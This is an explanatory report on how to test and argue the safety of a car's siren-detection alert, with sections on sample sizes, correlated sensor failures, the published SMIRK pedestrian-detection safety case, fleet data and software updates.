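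In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) suggest a rule of thumb that assumes two frames are strongly related if the car has moved less than a metre between them, and nearly unrelated after ten metres. At 50 km/h, successive frames are less than half a metre apart. But ten metres is too short for a siren detector, because wind noise or a muddy lens can last for the whole approach, so it is safer to count each approach once.

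*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) calculates margins of error on nuScenes by resampling whole scenes instead of frames. The 6,019 validation frames come from only 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each. If a detector had no failures in this set, counting frames would suggest a failure rate below 0.05%, while counting scenes would support only a rate below 2%.

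Counting recorded sequences instead of frames can leave a test with too little data to show anything. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested lidar detectors that reject a detection if its uncertainty is above a threshold. They chose the threshold in one condition so that wrong detections stayed within a limit, then checked whether the limit still held in another. When they counted sequences, neither KITTI nor nuScenes had enough to show that any target limit was met. When they counted frames, some thresholds chosen at short range or in clear weather broke the limit at long range or in rain.

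In the same study, the usual measure of how well uncertainty separates right detections from wrong ones did not fall in rain, so it did not show that the threshold had stopped working. Where a threshold still met its limit in a new condition, it rejected most of the correct detections. Patel and Jung therefore recommend reporting the share of correct detections that a threshold keeps. Without that figure, a system such as the siren alert could meet a limit on false alerts by hardly ever alerting anyone.

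Each condition needs its own count for the same reason. If 150 of 3,000 approaches take place in heavy rain and the system detects them all, the test shows that the miss rate in rain is below 2%, not that it is below 0.1%. A conformal guarantee does not remove this need, because it also averages over conditions.

Test runs can also resemble each other. Driving one ambulance past the car 3,000 times would show little about how the detector handles other sirens. The test needs many vehicles, places and days, and the analysis should treat runs with the same vehicle on the same road as a group.

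### Two sensors and one rainstorm

Engineers can test the microphones and cameras separately and multiply their miss rates only if the sensors' errors are independent. If they are, and each sensor misses 1% of approaches, both will miss the same approach 0.01% of the time. Engineers could then check each sensor with about 300 approaches instead of testing the pair with 30,000.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) made this argument for whole vehicles. It proposed testing independently built subsystems separately, which would take on the order of 10⁵ examples instead of 10⁹. It also stated that some pairs of sensors have completely uncorrelated errors. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) used the same reasoning to conclude that two sensing channels that each fail with probability p fail together with probability p².

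The correct formula does not assume independence:

P(both miss) = P(camera misses) × P(microphones miss, given that the camera misses)

Heavy rain can soil a camera lens and drown out a siren, so both sensors can fail together. Suppose the camera and the microphones each miss 1% of approaching emergency vehicles, and the microphones miss 10% of the vehicles that the camera misses. Both sensors then miss 1% × 10% = 0.1% of vehicles, ten times the rate if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors would be only 0.09, which an engineer could easily dismiss as negligible.

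Gottschalk and colleagues found a much stronger correlation, close to 0.60, between the errors of neural networks that classified small images, even when the networks had different training data and designs. At that correlation, two detectors that each miss 1% of cases would both miss about 0.6%, so the second would hardly help. Special training could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. Using different simulated sensors reduced the correlation more effectively, though not enough to deliver the full saving in test data. A microphone and a camera probably share fewer causes of failure than two networks looking at the same picture, but nobody appears to have published the correlation between their errors for siren detection.

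Measuring how often the microphones miss approaches that the camera also misses takes as much work as testing the combined system. To show that this happens in fewer than 10% of camera misses, engineers need about 30 camera misses with no microphone miss among them. If the camera misses 1% of approaches, collecting those 30 takes about 3,000 approaches, the same number needed to show directly that the pair misses fewer than one in 1,000. Covering the camera lens would be quicker, but it would leave out storms, which affect both sensors.

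Betschinske and colleagues accept that redundancy can reduce testing, provided engineers first analyse whether the channels share causes of failure. For the siren alert, redundancy does not reduce the testing needed for cases where the ambulance is hidden or silent, because only one sensor can detect it.

### SMIRK, a published safety case

Companies rarely publish their safety cases, but Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) released a complete one in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. It covers the pedestrian-recognition part of SMIRK, a research emergency-braking system that exists only in a simulator. They also released the code and data.

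The safety case followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. The method has six stages: setting the scope, writing safety requirements for the learned component, managing the data, training the model, verifying it on data not used in training, and testing it inside the whole system. The stages produce 34 documents or other items of evidence. Each stage ends with an argument, and the six arguments form the safety case.

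The main claim was that the pedestrian component meets its safety requirements within its conditions of use. Those conditions covered only a rural single-lane road on a clear day, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

When the radar finds an object less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a monitor checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image, then tries to rebuild it. It rebuilds familiar images well, so a large error suggests something unfamiliar, such as a traffic cone mistaken for a person, and in that case the car does not brake.

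Engineers who had not helped to develop the model tested it on 208,884 new images. The main results were:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per 100 images within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

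The detector alone failed the third requirement, and the monitor fixed that by cutting false positives from 330 to 23. But misses within 80 metres rose from 210 to 2,972. Borg and colleagues had judged needless braking to be very hard for a driver to control, whereas a driver can still brake for a missed pedestrian. That is a reasonable argument for accepting some extra misses, but the monitor added a lot of them, about nine for each false positive it removed.

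The limit for the fourth requirement is also inconsistent. The specification allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, but in the test report Borg and colleagues compared the results with a limit of 3%. With the monitor on, the component scored 2.3%, which meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit.

In the published breakdown, all 2,762 extra misses caused by the monitor were within 50 metres, where braking is most urgent. The test images showed three figures: a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. The construction worker accounted for 2,546 of the extra misses and the businesswoman for 13, plausibly because the training images showed only people in casual or business clothes. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it, so an error in one frame could stop the car from braking for a road worker at all.

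In the simulator, SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian. It still hit the pedestrian in two of them, once at almost full speed, because the person started too close. It never braked in the 13 scenarios with cones, cubes and similar objects. It also passed all 38 scenarios when their numbers were slightly altered. But 25 successes out of 25 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 11%, and the 208,884 images came from fewer than 1,900 simulated scenes with three people in them.

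Borg and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator had few realistic objects that could be mistaken for a pedestrian, and that every pedestrian had the same radar signature. None of the performance requirements concerns calibration, and the tests did not include a driver. The safety case is still valuable because it discloses enough for readers to find its weak points. A company that published only "all requirements met" would have hidden both the changed limit and the construction worker.

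### What later work adds

Several later projects build on AMLAS. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to systems that learn by trial and error, and *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) covers driving models that combine vision, language and action. These are of little help for a siren detector, which needs neither trial-and-error learning nor a driving model of that kind.

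*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) is closer to the siren problem. It takes a safety case for an object detector in automated parking and links confidence in each part of the argument to evidence about the model and its operation. This addresses a criticism in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* that AMLAS covers development much more than what happens afterwards.

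Lin and Dutta (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, question monitors like SMIRK's more directly. Because an unfamiliar input may not lead to an unsafe outcome, Lin and Dutta instead predict whether the vehicle is about to break a safety rule, such as keeping clear of obstacles. They tested this on collision avoidance with small and full-size race cars. A similar monitor for a siren alert would check whether an unfamiliar sound makes the system miss vehicles, instead of rejecting every unfamiliar sound.

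### What each kind of test can prove

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| New recordings, sorted by condition | Miss rate and calibration in each condition | Conditions that nobody recorded |
| Injected sensor faults | Whether the system notices a dead microphone or covered camera | How often such faults occur, and faults with a shared cause |
| Track tests | Whether the whole car alerts in time, with real wind and tyre noise | Echoes and traffic in a city |
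| Simulation | Which combinations of errors and events are dangerous | Whether real sensors behave in the same way |
| Silent running in customers' cars | False alerts and rare conditions in ordinary driving | Drivers' reactions, and vehicles that both sensors miss |
| Driver studies | Whether people respond, and whether they come to rely on the alert | Behaviour after months of use |

Simulation makes it easy to try many combinations. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes an experiment that fed 200 kinds of perception error to a simulated car, with about 50 valid runs of each, and compared them with some 9,000 runs without errors. This is a good way to find out which errors matter, but 50 runs are too few to show that any of them is safe, because the collision rate could still be almost 6% even if none of those runs ended in a collision.

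Silent running means the detector works in a customer's car without alerting the driver. It is the only practical way to collect thousands of natural approaches. If a car encounters one siren in every 1,000 minutes, 3,000 approaches take 50,000 hours of driving. Ten test cars running eight hours a day would need almost two years, while 10,000 customers driving an hour a day would need five days. Rare conditions would take longer. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out that limited storage, limited bandwidth and the protection of personal data restrict what a company can collect this way. Microphones make the privacy problem worse, since they may record passers-by.

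The hardest part is finding the misses. If the microphones miss an ambulance and a camera later picks up its lights, the car can save the recording for someone to check. If both miss it, the log has no record of the ambulance. Engineers could look for these misses by comparing the cars' positions with those of ambulances, if the ambulance services agreed to share them. Without some independent record, engineers can use silent running to measure false alerts but not the joint miss rate.

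A driver study has to be larger than most of those described earlier. If 60% of drivers make way in time without the alert and 80% do with it, a study needs about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It should also include a drive in which the alert fails after working several times, because that is the only way to see whether people have stopped listening for themselves.

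None of these tests makes road driving unnecessary. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce it, including simulation and tests of selected scenarios, and concluded that none could fully replace it.

### When an update cancels the evidence

Software updates can invalidate a safety case that was sound when the vehicle was sold. Betschinske and colleagues warn that even a small change to a system can greatly alter its behaviour, so results from the old version may no longer apply.

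Repeating every test after each update takes a long time. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (2026) examined five updates to adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, which could be combined into 11 new configurations. Running all 224 simulated tests took 59 hours, so repeating them for every configuration would take 649 hours. The study therefore looks for ways to order the tests so that those most likely to fail run first.

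Another approach is to work out which evidence a change affects. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (Murphy et al., 2025) proposes a formal method that checks each item of evidence after a change, then gives each claim the lowest status of anything that supports it. So if the calibration results are out of date, the main claim is in doubt too, however good the other results are. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) notes that evidence of a simulator's realism can likewise stay valid for some claims but not others, and that researchers still need methods to tell which.

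*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and similar machines, recommends targeted tests after minor changes and a renewed evaluation after major ones. It adds that a better average score is not a sufficient reason to release an update. For the siren alert, those principles suggest the following rules, which are proposals:

- After any change to the detector, engineers rerun all stored recordings and check misses, false alerts and calibration in each condition. A clear decline in one condition blocks the update even if the average improves.
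- After a change to a microphone, its housing or a camera, they make new recordings, because the old ones no longer match what the detector receives.
- After a change to the alert's sound, appearance or threshold, they repeat the driver study.
- Before a wide release, the new version runs silently alongside the old one.

Stored recordings also become less reliable as a test with repeated use, because developers who see the results after every update will gradually tune the detector to those recordings. Part of the set therefore has to be replaced with recordings the developers have never used.

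Changes on the road, such as a new siren in a city or streets made quieter by electric cars, are also a reason to review the evidence. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) treats a breach of a safety performance indicator, like those that UL 4600 requires, as a sign that the safety case may need updating. For this alert, one indicator could be the monthly rate of false alerts in each country, and another could be the share of outputs near 5% that turn out to be real. If either moves outside its limit, the company has to correct the argument or switch the alert off.

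### Is this too much for a warning?

A carmaker could raise the serious objection that a siren alert only gives advice, so a driver whose alert misses an ambulance is no worse off than a driver without one. Demanding 18,000 approaches across six conditions would then only keep a useful function off the market.

ISO 21448 offers a way to scale the evidence to the risk. As Betschinske and colleagues explain, the acceptable rate of an error can be higher if the error seldom leads to harm:

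acceptable error rate = acceptable harm rate / probability that an error causes harm

Suppose drivers notice 80% of ambulances without any alert, and one in 20 of the rest leads to harm, such as a serious delay. A missed alert then causes harm 1% of the time (0.2 × 0.05). If the company and its assessor accept one case of harm in 10,000 approaches, the alert can miss up to 1% of them, and 300 approaches per condition are enough to show that it stays within that limit.

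A system that also moves the car aside needs far stronger evidence, mainly about false detections. The figures below are proposals based on these assumptions.

| Evidence | Alert only | Alert and moving aside |
|---|---|---|
| Approaches without a miss, per condition | 300 | 3,000 |
| Driving without a false detection | 50 hours | 30,000 hours |
| Outputs checked at each confidence level | 200 | 1,825 |
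| Driver study | Yes | Yes, including takeovers |

Only silent running could provide the 30,000 hours needed to show fewer than one false manoeuvre in 10,000 hours. Testing the alert in six conditions would take 1,800 approaches. That is a lot of work, but a carmaker could do it, especially if several companies shared recordings. Proving that a driverless car is safe would take far more. Gottschalk and colleagues estimated that direct statistical proof of better-than-human perception would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled frames and cost more than €1 trillion.

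The driver study is the one item a company should not cut, because the case for the smaller numbers depends on it. If drivers start to rely on the alert and notice only 40% of ambulances on their own, a missed alert causes harm three times as often. The company would then need about 900 approaches per condition instead of 300, and the claim that a missed alert leaves the driver no worse off would be false.
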